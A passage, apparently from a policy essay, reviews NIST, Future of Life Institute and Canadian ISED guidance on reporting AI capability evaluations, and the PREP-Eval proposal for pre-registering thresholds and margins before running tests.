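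A second draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The International Network's guidance builds on this draft, but does not cover how to interpret results and refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents. Evaluators most need help in those two areas to get from a score of 55% to a claim about risk.

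The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about elicitation for models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It credits Anthropic with reporting flexible token limits in hacking tests, and results over five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These details help a reader tell a single attempt from the best of five. But a reader would also need to know how many prompts the developer tried, whether it chose among them using the same tasks it reported results for, and how many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The comparison dates from November 2025, and developers have since released newer models with their own documentation.

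*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to publish enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. But publishing more afterwards doesn't prevent a developer from choosing its margin once it has seen the score. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance as well as reporting it. The evaluator in the invented example could have used this protocol to commit to the threshold of 85, the rules for sorting failures and the 8-point margin before running any tasks. A developer that disliked the result could still argue that 8 points was too much, but everyone would know that it had accepted the figure beforehand.
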